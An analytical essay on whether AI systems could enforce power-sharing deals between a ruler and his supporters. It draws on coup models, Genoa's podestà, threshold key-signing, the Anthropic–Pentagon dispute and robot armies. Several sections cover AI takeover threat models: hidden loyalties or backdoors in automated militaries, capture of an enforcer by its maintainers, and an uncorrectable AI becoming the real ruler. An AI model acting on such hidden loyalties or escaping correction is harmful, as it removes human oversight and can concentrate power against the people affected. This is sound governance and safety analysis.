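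Invented numbers can illustrate their model. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth 0.5, and death or prison is worth 0. His army has a strength of 4 and the ruler's guard has a strength of 1, so a coup would succeed with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Attempting one lowers his payoff by 0.1. If he stays loyal or his coup succeeds, he must then fight an enemy of strength *T*, whom he defeats with probability 4/(4 + *T*). If he loses, he gets nothing.

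| Enemy's strength | Chance of defeating it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 33% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A stronger enemy makes both options worth less, but the cost of a coup stays the same. At a strength of 8 the general is indifferent, and above that he stays loyal. More generally, if *A* is the strength of his army, *b* the value of his position and *c* the cost of a coup, he stays loyal when

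*T* ≥ (*A*/*c*) × [*A*/(*A* + 1) − *b* − *c*].

In this model, a ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always keep his general loyal, although he may have to leave the army too weak to win. Coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who expects an enemy of strength 12 might give his general an army of strength 4. If the general then learns that the enemy's strength is only 4, he rebels.

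For an AI enforcer, the outside enemy might be a foreign intelligence service trying to hack it. An engineer who took over the system would have to keep the hackers out without the state's help, which might discourage him from trying. But security engineers know far more about that threat than a ruler or a general does, which is when the model predicts disloyalty. They could also exaggerate the threat to get wider access.

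In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a nervous ruler also does better to appoint the most competent general available and limit the general's resources than to appoint a loyal incompetent, as is commonly recommended, because the ruler has to pay for resources but not for competence. The same advice seems sensible for choosing who maintains the enforcer, since a good engineer with narrow permissions is safer than a bad one who can change everything.

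Guards can also fail a ruler without attacking him. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that soldiers may decline to fight off an uprising because a competent army often survives a change of regime. In the last row of the table, fighting for the ruler is worth about 0.13 to the general. If the enemy would keep him in a post worth 0.2, he would do better to let the enemy in. Paine concludes that a competent army is reliably loyal only against radical movements that threaten the whole elite, including the officers.

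This considerably weakens McMahon and Slantchev's result, and it probably applies even more to engineers. Whoever won a power struggle would want people who understood the enforcer, so the engineers could expect to keep their jobs. If the enforcer crashed on the night of a purge, an engineer could fail the council just by not answering his phone, and nobody could easily prove that he had done it on purpose.

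### Genoa's hired outsider

Medieval Genoa tried giving an enforcer's job to a person. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had most of the city's armed men and money, and no ruler stood above them. *Building a State*, by the economic historian Avner Greif, describes how each clan at first kept the peace by being strong enough to make an attack unprofitable. Trading privileges abroad would have made Genoa richer but also more tempting to seize, so the clans had less reason to seek them.

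According to Greif's *Self-enforcing Political System and Economic Growth* (1997), an outside military threat made it easier for Genoa's clans to cooperate, much as it makes a general more loyal in McMahon and Slantchev's model. The balance between the clans later broke down, and they fought long civil wars. From 1194 the Genoese hired a podestà, an outsider who governed the city for a short term and brought his own judges and a small force of soldiers. He could not trade or marry in Genoa, which made it harder for a clan to win him over.

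An example with invented numbers shows why the podestà's force had to be small. Suppose each clan has a strength of 10 and the podestà has 4. If one clan attacks, the podestà joins the other, and together they have 14 against 10. If he tries to take the city for himself, either clan can defeat him. A clan might offer him a share of the city to help destroy its rival, but once the rival was gone, he would have 4 against the clan's 10 and couldn't force the clan to hand over his share. The clan's commitment problem would therefore protect the city against this kind of bribe, unless the clan gave him his share in advance.

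A podestà with a strength of 1 would be even easier to control, but he might not deter anyone. With a strength of 12, he could defeat either clan alone and would have a good chance of becoming the ruler.

Greif finds that the podestà system restored cooperation between the clans in the short run but undermined political order in the long run, because it left the clans in place and gave them a reason to stay armed. In the example, if one clan's strength grows from 10 to 16, the podestà and the other clan have only 14 between them and can no longer stop it. Each clan must therefore keep up with the other.

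An AI enforcer could have the same modest role, controlling enough money and ammunition to tip a conflict but not to decide one alone. Engineers who captured it would then gain much less. But the ruler and his generals would both have to keep their own soldiers, and could still end up in an arms race.

### Three keys out of five

Splitting the update key limits what any one maintainer can do. Suppose five people each hold a share, and the enforcer accepts any update that three of them sign. Three dishonest holders could still approve a harmful change, or block a necessary one because the other two signatures wouldn't be enough.

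If a ruler has a 10 percent chance of buying each holder, independently of the others, his chance of getting at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent. If all five work for one employer who can order them to sign, and he has a 10 percent chance of buying the employer, his chance is 10 percent. The five keys then protect the council no better than one would.

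The number of signatures also matters. The next table assumes five independent holders.

| Signatures required | Chance he can force an update through | Chance he can block one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The parties could require more signatures for some changes than for others. They might require four to rewrite the enforcer's instructions, since a delay there would rarely do much harm, but only three to fix a security flaw.

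Real key holders are unlikely to be independent. If just two of the five share a boss, whom the ruler has a 10 percent chance of buying, his chance of getting three signatures rises from 0.9 to 2.8 percent. If the holders all live in the capital, he could also arrest them on the same night.

Letting each side choose its own holders can make things worse. Suppose the ruler appoints two, the council appoints two, and they agree on a neutral fifth. The ruler then has two of the three signatures he needs, and if he has a 10 percent chance of bribing each of the other three holders, he succeeds 27 percent of the time. Requiring the signatures of all four appointed holders would reduce this to 1 percent, because he would have to bribe both of the council's, but it would also let either side block every update.

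Bribery is also more likely to succeed the longer the same people hold their positions. If each of five holders independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupted each year, and anyone corrupted stays that way, the ruler has a 33 percent chance of controlling three within five years. If five new people took over every year, his chance over the same period would be about 4 percent. This is a reason for short terms like the podestà's. But somebody would have to choose the new holders, and the ruler could try to bribe that person instead.

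### A supplier that could not reach its own model

A dispute in the United States shows how much influence an AI company keeps after delivering a model. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and he designated it a supply-chain risk.

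The Pentagon warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company couldn't see what military users typed either. To change the model, it had to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before anyone used it. The prohibited uses were terms in a contract, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

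In that order, dated 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and was arguing instead that it could not trust the company.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas had told the lawyers to set aside the idea of a real-time kill switch and consider the model's unpredictability, as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic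 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

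The technical evidence is encouraging for designers of AI enforcers. If a company hands over a fixed copy and loses all access to it, the company can no longer command the enforcer or switch it off. It can still influence the enforcer through the model's earlier training and through the next version. Katsas's concern about constrained models therefore still applies, since a model's training might lead it to refuse an order even if its maker could no longer access it.

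Emergencies could also give a supplier more influence than the technology does. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in military decisions. But if an agreement let a supplier approve emergency releases of ammunition, the supplier would be most powerful when the country was under attack. The ruler and council would do better to agree on the rules for emergency releases in advance.

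The Pentagon also continued to depend on a company it had just called a security risk. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert cites reports that American forces used Claude in their operations in Iran within hours of the designation. The Pentagon made a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day, but it allowed six months to remove Anthropic's products. A supplier has some bargaining power until its customer can replace it. But the Pentagon had other suppliers and the power to exclude Anthropic from military work, which the company says cost it billions of dollars, so this doesn't look like a case of a supplier becoming the ruler.

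Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position in the case on the grounds that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system. An AI enforcer is meant to restrict what a ruler does with his army, so he could always call its supplier a security risk and switch to one he controlled. Anthropic could challenge its designation in court, but the ruler's generals would have no court strong enough to stop him. They would need an agreement that required their signatures before he could change suppliers, and an enforcer that withheld something he wanted if he tried to change them without their consent.

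### Handing the maintenance to other AI systems

If human maintainers are the weak point, other AI systems could do most of their work. They could write and test security fixes, monitor the power supply, and move the enforcer to another site if its current site failed. A maintenance AI has no family to threaten and no use for a bribe, and it could keep a record of every change.

But somebody trained the maintenance AI, and somebody can update it. A second AI could check those updates, but it would also need a maintainer. This is the regress of guardians, which the Roman poet Juvenal described when he asked who will guard the guards themselves.

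Adding layers of guards can make the enforcer less safe if each layer can rewrite everything below it, rather than only block changes. If there are three such layers and the ruler has an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each, his chance of controlling the enforcer is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, because he needs to capture only one. If every change instead needs approval from three separate systems, his chance is 0.1 percent, though capturing any one of them would still let him block a change.

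Two AI systems could also maintain each other without needing a third, but people would still run the buildings and deliver the chips. This would be true even if the systems came from rival companies so that one hidden loyalty couldn't corrupt both.

Automation may hide the regress by reducing the number of people who would notice something wrong. If a harmful change has to pass ten engineers, each with a 20 percent chance of spotting and reporting it, it gets through about 11 percent of the time. If AI does the work and two engineers supervise it, the change gets through 64 percent of the time, unless the AI reports it. Those two supervisors might have more power than all ten engineers had, even though the maintenance would look more independent of people.

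AI could end the regress completely if it also ran the power stations, made the chips and defended the sites with robots. There would then be no human maintainers to bribe or threaten, but nobody could correct the enforcer. If it had a flaw or a hidden loyalty that the original tests had missed, the ruler and his supporters would be stuck with it. The real ruler would then be the enforcer, or whoever had secretly shaped its goals.

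A less ambitious solution is to have the human guardians check one another, so that nobody has final control. The ruler's soldiers could guard one copy of the enforcer, a general's troops another, and a foreign government a third. Each side's engineers could watch the others', and any of them could alert the whole council. The captains in Myerson's court similarly protect one another without a judge above them. But this arrangement works only while the general has troops who would fight to keep the ruler out of the data centre they guard.

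## What happens to the bargain when supporters are no longer needed

A general whose troops guard a data centre has a hold over the ruler only while the ruler can't guard it without him. If robots could do the job, the general would lose that hold, and AI might do the same to officials, party notables and financiers. Supporters are dispensable when they could all stop working without threatening the ruler. The argument that he would then stop keeping his promises to them has four steps:

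1. A ruler keeps his promises because his supporters can punish him for breaking them.
2. They can punish him because he needs their work.
3. AI systems that obey him will be able to do that work.
4. His supporters will then lose the power to punish him, and he will have no reason to keep his promises.

### An army loyal to one man

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought give the fullest version of this argument. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace all these people with systems that are "singularly loyal" to one person. Unlike a secret loyalty, a singular loyalty can be open, so everyone may know that the systems put the ruler's orders first.

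Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI to be this obedient by default, because other people will want it to follow the law. But a head of state has an obvious reason to push for obedience, and a crisis gives him an excuse to hurry. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles what the robots should do when the two conflict. A dictator might not face that conflict, because he can change the law.

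Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders or leak them. AI systems doing their jobs might do neither, and strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work. After a coup, the new leader could replace the people who had helped him with AI, including his closest allies. A general who helps a ruler automate the army might therefore be dismissed once the ruler no longer needs him.

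In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The officers had the guns, but the country couldn't function well without everyone else's cooperation. Davidson thinks that powerful enough AI might let such a government replace the people who refused to cooperate.

The argument assumes AI that outperforms top human experts and can control robots as capable as soldiers. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond the systems of the time. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. No ruler has yet replaced his supporters with such AI, so the argument relies on reasoning about incentives and on imperfect historical parallels.

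### Fewer allies to pay, and fewer to fear

In Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler holds a share λ of the country's power and recruits allies until his coalition holds a share κ. AI that works for him would raise λ. In the running example, λ starts at 0.2 and κ is 0.6. Suppose the allies can see the revenue.

A higher λ has two opposite effects. The ruler needs fewer allies, so he saves less by cheating them. But a larger fraction of them, ρ\* = 0.2/(0.6 − λ), must defect to remove him, so their threat is weaker. If λ rises to 0.35, four-fifths of his allies must defect instead of half. With a punishment of *r* = 1 for a failed rebellion, the chance φ that a rebellion succeeds falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The minimum δ, the patience he needs to keep his word, is then

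0.25/(0.25 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75) ≈ 0.41.

The table shows how this minimum changes with λ, both for that punishment and for one almost twice as harsh.

| Ruler's share of power (λ) | Power he must recruit | Allies who must defect | Minimum δ, *r* = 1 | Minimum δ, *r* = 1.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.63 |
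| 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.86 |

With the milder punishment, the ruler's promises become steadily more believable, because he has fewer people to pay and they can still threaten him. With the harsher one, his promises become slightly more believable at first and then much less so. By the last row, a rebellion has only a 5 percent chance of success. Boix and Svolik generally argue that a stronger ruler makes power-sharing harder, but they acknowledge in a footnote that, for this reason, the effect of λ is ambiguous. AI that helped a ruler catch and punish rebels would make the harsher column the more realistic one.

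Even where the ruler's promises become more believable, he makes them to fewer people. When λ rises from 0.2 to 0.35, he drops allies who hold 0.15 of the country's power, more than a third of his coalition. The bargain can therefore cover fewer and fewer people for some time before it ends, and the supporters who remain may see little wrong with it.

Above λ = 0.4, everyone else together holds less than 0.6 of the power, so no coalition without the ruler can govern. His supporters can still withhold their help, but they can't replace him. If λ is 0.5, for example, he needs allies who hold only 0.1, and he can choose them from notables who together hold 0.5. He would fall short only if people holding more than four-fifths of that 0.5 refused him. Each of them would have little to gain by refusing, because no challenger could reward them with ministries. Above λ = 0.6, the ruler can govern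 alone.

The argument's second step therefore combines two kinds of power, withholding help from the ruler and replacing him, which supporters can lose at different times. A ruler may still need some of their help long after they can no longer replace him.

### Rulers who came to need fewer allies

The clearest historical case is Stalin, who in Boix and Svolik's account became too strong for the Politburo to restrain. He still needed officials to run the ministries and command the armies, but he could replace any one of them. His associates regained autonomy during the Second World War, when he depended more on their work, which supports the claim that a ruler's need for his supporters gives them power. It also suggests that a ruler who could use AI to run a war would not have to loosen his control over his associates to win it.

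Boix and Svolik also test their theory on legislatures in dictatorships since 1950. They reason that a ruler needs fewer allies if most of the country's exports come from one product, because he can easily control the income and use it to pay subordinates. A dictator without a legislature has about a 1 in 8 chance of creating one in a given year in a highly diversified economy, but only about a 1 in 28 chance in a single-product economy. However, they find no significant effect for countries where oil makes up at least a third of exports, which is surprising if rulers need fewer allies when income is easy to control.

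A possible explanation from *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?* (2008) is that dictators who depend on domestic investment create legislatures that can restrain them, because investors would otherwise fear confiscation. Dictators who rely on natural resource revenue may also have legislatures, but they use them to bribe and divide the opposition, so counting legislatures would not distinguish the two cases.

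Foreign support may be a closer parallel to AI, because it can give a ruler money and weapons that he would otherwise have to get from people at home. Many dictators lost such support when the Cold War ended. Boix and Svolik estimate that the yearly chance of creating a legislature then rose from 3.6 to 6.9 percent in single-product economies and from 17 to 26 percent in highly diversified ones. This fits the idea that rulers share more power when they need more help at home, but Western governments were also pressing dictators to reform in the 1990s, which could explain some of the increase.

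AI could also make governments less dependent on the wider population. Forethought compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live on income from natural resources to become less accountable to their citizens. A government that could raise most of its revenue by taxing AI companies would have less economic reason to keep its citizens prosperous, and it would depend less on its tax officials.

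### Why supporters might help to replace one another

Selectorate theory distinguishes the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs, from the selectorate, the larger group from which he can choose them. Leaders like to depend on a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, 2022). Such a coalition is cheap to pay, and its members fear losing their places.

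AI could shrink the coalition. In the earlier example, a challenger who needed 50 of 500 eligible people had to offer a defector ten times his present pay. If AI reduced the 50 to five, the defector would have a one in a hundred chance of keeping his place under the challenger and would want a hundred times his pay. The theory therefore predicts that the remaining supporters would be very loyal, at least while the ruler still needed them.

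This assumes that the challenger has the same AI. A challenger without it would still need 50 people, so he could more credibly promise to keep them, but he might have much more trouble winning.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also note that members of a winning coalition may support a purge if they expect to survive it, because a smaller coalition can leave more for each of them. A ruler could use this to automate his government in stages. Suppose he pays 50 supporters 2 units each and replaces ten of them with AI. He saves 20 units and gives half of that to the other 40, who now receive 2.25 each. He can then replace another ten in the same way, each time needing support only from those who expect to stay.

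Supporters who looked further ahead would resist at the first stage. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the weaker of two men refuses to help remove a third because he knows he would be next. But his refusal works because the men need one another to win. A ruler with enough machines might not need anyone's help to remove the last group.

There is some evidence that rulers narrow their coalitions when they fear a coup. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated the risk of coups and revolutions from leaders' health and experience, economic conditions and existing institutions. They found that these risks predicted changes in institutions at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did. Regimes with a high risk of coups tended to become more autocratic, and those with a high risk of revolution more democratic. A bad economy or a leader's illness could also change institutions directly,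 so the pattern doesn't prove that fear was the cause.

### What machines do in 2026

Armies have begun to replace soldiers with machines in some dangerous jobs, but people still control the machines. Reservistenverband's *Der kommende Krieg mit Robotern* (2026) calls Ukraine the pioneer of war with ground robots. Noone's *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes an attack on five Russian soldiers hiding in buildings north of Dobropillya, behind Ukrainian lines. Three armed aircraft and two armed ground vehicles killed them. Human operators controlled all five machines remotely, and no Ukrainian troops were present.

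Most ground robots do less dramatic work. Ukrainian ground robots completed 25,143 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky has asked the defence industry for at least 50,000 of these robots. ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* reports that they might eventually take over up to a third of the infantry's functions at the front. A former defence minister wants to go further and have humanoid robots take over soldiers' tasks, according to Johnsen's *Vil sende robothær mot Russland* (2026).

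Livingstone (2026) explains in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukraine, a democracy, turned to robots because Russia has more soldiers. An autocrat might want them because too few of his soldiers would fire on protesters, and even partial automation could help him. Suppose he needs 1,000 soldiers to clear protesters from the capital. His garrison has 5,000, but only one in ten would fire on a crowd, which gives him 500. If robots let 200 operators do the same job, he has more than enough. He still needs people, but he can choose the most obedient ones.

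Police forces and ministries also use AI to find suspects and make routine decisions. In the Chinese anti-corruption cases, software flagged suspicious records, but people investigated the suspects and made the arrests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes algorithms handling vast numbers of regulatory and enforcement decisions without meaningful oversight. This removes the discretion that officials might have used to quietly ignore a bad order.

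*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that governments in conflict will find AI attractive for administrative, intelligence and coordination jobs that people used to do, and argues that the effect on institutions will depend on whether AI mainly helps human overseers or replaces them. AI models have improved greatly since Davidson and colleagues wrote, and paperwork is easier to automate than arrests. Still, no ruler in 2026 could dismiss his army, police and civil service and expect to stay in power.

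### Work that still needs people

If AI could do 95 percent of the army's work, the people who did the other 5 percent could still stop the army from operating. Each of them might even have more power than before, because the army would depend on fewer people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that AI raises a state's capacity but makes its leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Engineers and chip suppliers might therefore become the supporters the leader needs.

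Essential work protects people only if the ruler can't find someone else to do it. A thousand technicians who could each be replaced in a week are about as vulnerable as Stalin's officials were. Ten technicians are much safer if only they know how to repair a system, though the ruler then has a strong reason to train replacements. A small group is also easier to watch and to pay well.

Supporters offer influence as well as labour. A provincial governor may be useful because local people follow him, and they won't transfer their loyalty to software that processes his paperwork. The notables in Boix and Svolik's model have this kind of influence. The ruler will need it as long as he governs by consent or habit, but he will need it much less if he can police the province with robots.

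### Supporters with machines of their own

AI raises the ruler's share of power only if he controls more of the AI than his supporters do. In the running example, the ruler began with 0.2 of the total power and everyone else with 0.8. Suppose AI doubles that total.

| Share of the new AI power the ruler controls | Ruler's share of all power (λ) | His position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 0.60 | He can govern alone |
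| Half | 0.35 | He needs fewer allies, who can still replace him |
| One-fifth | 0.20 | No change |

A general with his own drones or a financier who owns data centres could therefore remain as strong as before. Forethought similarly argues that a small group would struggle to seize a country if everyone had access to powerful AI, because different groups could keep one another in check. It recommends buying military AI from several providers and ensuring that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

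This is a serious answer to the argument, but it protects only supporters who obtain AI. A party elder without AI may lose his place to a data-centre owner, even if the ruler still has to share power with someone. A dictator also has strong reasons to keep the best systems for himself, and can cite national security to justify this. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to leave fewer organisations able to build frontier AI, which would make it easier for the dictator to control them all.

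### Machines that don't obey

An automated army is no use to a ruler if it serves someone else, which could happen if its maker gave it a secret loyalty or a rival hacked it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely. Tom Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a plotter might need to control only a tenth of the machines if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

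A cautious ruler might therefore keep some human supporters in reserve. Suppose he holds 0.6 of all power, including 0.4 from machines. If a quarter of the machines went over to a rival, his share would fall to 0.5, and he would again need allies who held 0.1. But supporters strong enough to rescue him could also threaten him, so he would have to decide whether he trusted them more than the machines.

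AI might also refuse illegal orders. Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that once machines make up most of the security forces, constitutional protections will depend on the machines' loyalties. He argues that the machines should be able to reject illegal orders, as human soldiers are required to, and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Several factions would have to agree on the machines' principles and check them together. This would make the army itself something like an AI enforcer, but a dictator would accept it only if he still needed those factions.

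There is also a risk that nobody controls the machines. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of autonomous AI. He is mainly concerned with the limits of law, so his argument is of little help in estimating how likely a particular army is to lose control of its robots.

The possibility of disobedience protects supporters only if the ruler takes it seriously. Davidson points out that a ruler who knows his AI is misaligned would be unwise to give it an army, but one who wrongly believes it is loyal might do so. He would then dismiss his generals as readily as if he were right. The AI might later turn on him, but that wouldn't help the generals he had already dismissed.

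### A ruler who can afford to be generous

AI might make a country so rich that a ruler could keep his promises with a tiny share of his revenue. In the last row of the λ table, with the harsher punishment, he owes his allies 0.2 of the revenue and needs a δ of at least 0.86. If revenue grew tenfold and he still owed them the same amount of money, their share would be only 0.02. The minimum δ would fall to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.98), or about 0.34, even if a rebellion's chance of success stayed at 5 percent.

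Great wealth can therefore make even a weak threat of rebellion enough to keep a ruler paying his supporters. But if a rebellion had no chance of succeeding, a purely selfish ruler would pay them nothing, however rich he was.

Few people are purely selfish, and the richer a ruler is, the less he has to care about a supporter to be generous. Suppose both judge a gain or loss by its size relative to what they have. If the ruler has 10 and the supporter has 1, a gift of 1 costs the ruler a tenth of his fortune and doubles the supporter's. He will give it if he cares about the supporter's welfare at least 15 percent or so as much as his own. If he has 100, he needs to care only about 1.5 percent as much. A ruler might well care this much about an old comrade, or want people around him who remember his victories.

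But a ruler's generosity with money doesn't protect a supporter he fears. In the earlier example, the general's service was worth 10 to the ruler, who would lose 100 in a coup. The ruler kept him after a clean monitoring result cut the chance of a coup to 2 percent. If a machine could do most of the general's job, his service might be worth only 1 more than the machine's. Keeping him would then be worth 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1, so the ruler would dismiss him despite the clean result.

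A general with no troops left would be even less useful, but also less threatening, and the ruler might let him retire in comfort. A general is in the most danger when a machine can already do his job but he still commands enough soldiers to attempt a coup. He therefore has a reason to act before then.

A supporter who depends on the ruler's affection must also worry about the ruler's death. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain that supporters become less loyal when they think their leader is dying, because they doubt he will be there to reward them. At present, an heir needs many of the same people, so he has some reason to win them over. If he inherited an automated army, he could govern without them.

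## When both sides would accept such a device, and who outside the bargain pays

A general would gain most from an AI enforcer just before machines replaced his troops, but by then the ruler might have little reason to accept one. A new ruler who badly needs his generals has more reason to accept, but early enforcers may be too unreliable for the generals to trust. Whether the two sides ever agree depends partly on whether AI improves faster at enforcing bargains or at doing the supporters' work.

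### Three stages

Meng and colleagues give three conditions for a ruler to share power. His rivals must be able to punish him if he refuses, they must be willing to leave him in peace if he agrees, and he must prefer the deal to a fight. The table shows how these conditions might apply as the technology develops.

| Stage | What supporters gain by signing | What the ruler gains by signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
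| Supporters strong, technology immature | Little, because their troops protect them better | Help he badly needs, if they believe in the device |
| Both middling | Protection that could outlast their troops | He avoids a rebellion |
| Supporters weak, technology mature | A great deal | Almost nothing |

Weak new rulers are in the first position. Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's first president, took office without broad support, and Meng and colleagues cite him as a ruler who had to share power to prevent a coup. By contrast, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, a founding father of Côte d'Ivoire, was strong from the start, and such rulers can govern without constraints.

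Paine's model of power sharing suggests how reliable an early device would have to be. Supporters can threaten the ruler only in some years, which occur with probability *r*. In the other years he may try to cancel the deal, and *q* is the chance that something stops him. A rebellion would succeed with probability *p* and destroy a fraction *d* of everything worth having. Even if the ruler promised his supporters all the revenue, they would accept only if

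[1 − δ(1 − *r*)] / [1 − δ(1 − *r*)*q*] ≥ *p*(1 − *d*).

The left side is the average share the supporters would actually get, allowing for the years after the ruler had cancelled the deal. The right side is what they could expect from rebelling. If δ is 0.9, *r* is 0.2, *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, the device must stop him at least 42 percent of the time. If he promised them all the revenue in years when they could threaten him but only half in other years, it would have to stop him 64 percent of the time.

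In 2026 the generals couldn't reliably estimate *q*, because nobody can rule out that an AI system has a secret loyalty. They might still accept an AI auditor if they kept their troops, since they would then lose little if the auditor failed.

Supporters might also wait for a better deal. Paine shows that supporters who expect a power-sharing deal later will sometimes accept a one-off payment now, because the later deal would make them stronger. The ruler then sometimes gambles that money will be enough, and the supporters sometimes rebel. In Paine's model, however, supporters don't lose strength while they wait, as real supporters might.

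### Why a ruler may refuse a device that works

Suppose controlling the government is worth 100, a fight would destroy 20 of that value, and the supporters would win half the time. A ruler who refuses to share power and fights can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40.

Now suppose he accepts an enforcer that would open the ammunition depots to his supporters if he broke the agreement. This makes them more dangerous even if he keeps his word, which is the threat-enhancing effect. If their chance of winning a rebellion rises to 70 percent, he must leave them 0.7 × 80 = 56 to keep the peace. He keeps 44, so he signs. If it rises to 80 percent, he keeps only 36 and would rather fight now. In general, if sharing power raises their chance of winning from *p* to *p*′, he shares it only when

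(*p*′ − *p*)(1 − *d*) ≤ *d*.

The ruler may therefore refuse a device that works perfectly, even though he knows his supporters will rebel. He would refuse because they can't promise not to use their new strength to demand more. If they could promise to take no more than 50, each side would have 50 instead of the 40 it could expect from fighting.

An AI enforcer might make that promise believable if it opened the depots only after the ruler broke the agreement, and never to back a demand for more money. A defence minister can't limit his power this way, because he can use the same troops for either purpose. The ruler would also have to believe that his generals couldn't capture the enforcer. He would probably agree more readily to a foreign account that paid the generals directly, since it would help them less in a fight.

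He may also fear what Meng and colleagues call a snowball effect, in which a small concession gives his rivals enough influence to win larger ones.

### Supporters who see their decline coming

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have studied why two sides might fight even when both know exactly how strong they are. Powell shows in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that a rapid change in their relative strength can be enough to make them fight.

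Suppose revenue is 10 a year and δ is 0.9, so that all revenue from now on is worth 100 today. The supporters would win a rebellion half the time this year, but only a fifth of the time next year, when robots will guard the capital. Rebelling now is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 to them. Rebelling next year would be worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, or 14.4 in today's terms. Even if the ruler gave them all of this year's revenue to wait, they would get only 24.4, so they rebel now.

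The ruler would promise them a share of later revenue, but they know he could stop paying once they were weak. He can buy them off only if their chance of winning next year will be at least 42 percent. If revenue this year were 5 instead of 10, that chance would have to be at least 49 percent. A poor year therefore makes a rebellion more likely, as Powell also finds.

Supporters may not be sure that AI will replace them. If they think there is a 20 percent chance of the robots arriving next year, and otherwise expect no change, their expected chance of winning is 44 percent and the ruler can still buy them off. If they think the chance is 30 percent, he can't. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes a similar point about states that fear American AI: partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war because these states are unsure what the AI will be able to do.

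Some evidence suggests that threatened insiders strike first, but the theory is hard to test properly. According to *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), dictators who split up their armed forces face a significant risk of military retaliation, and such measures must be well timed to succeed. Meng and colleagues note that a crown prince may act against the ruler because he expects to lose his place. But *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a statistical test needs a measure of what leaders expected to happen, and that observable power is a poor substitute.

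### Signing before the decline

A reliable device could prevent the rebellion in the example. Suppose it guarantees the supporters 5 a year forever, which is worth 50. They prefer this to the 40 they could expect from rebelling, and the ruler would rather keep the other 50 than fight.

The device must still work after the supporters have become weak. If it fails next year, they get only what a rebellion would be worth by then. They will sign if the device has at least a 67 percent chance of surviving, or at least 51 percent if the ruler also gives them all of this year's revenue. A device that is far from perfect could therefore prevent a fight if both sides sign before the robots arrive.

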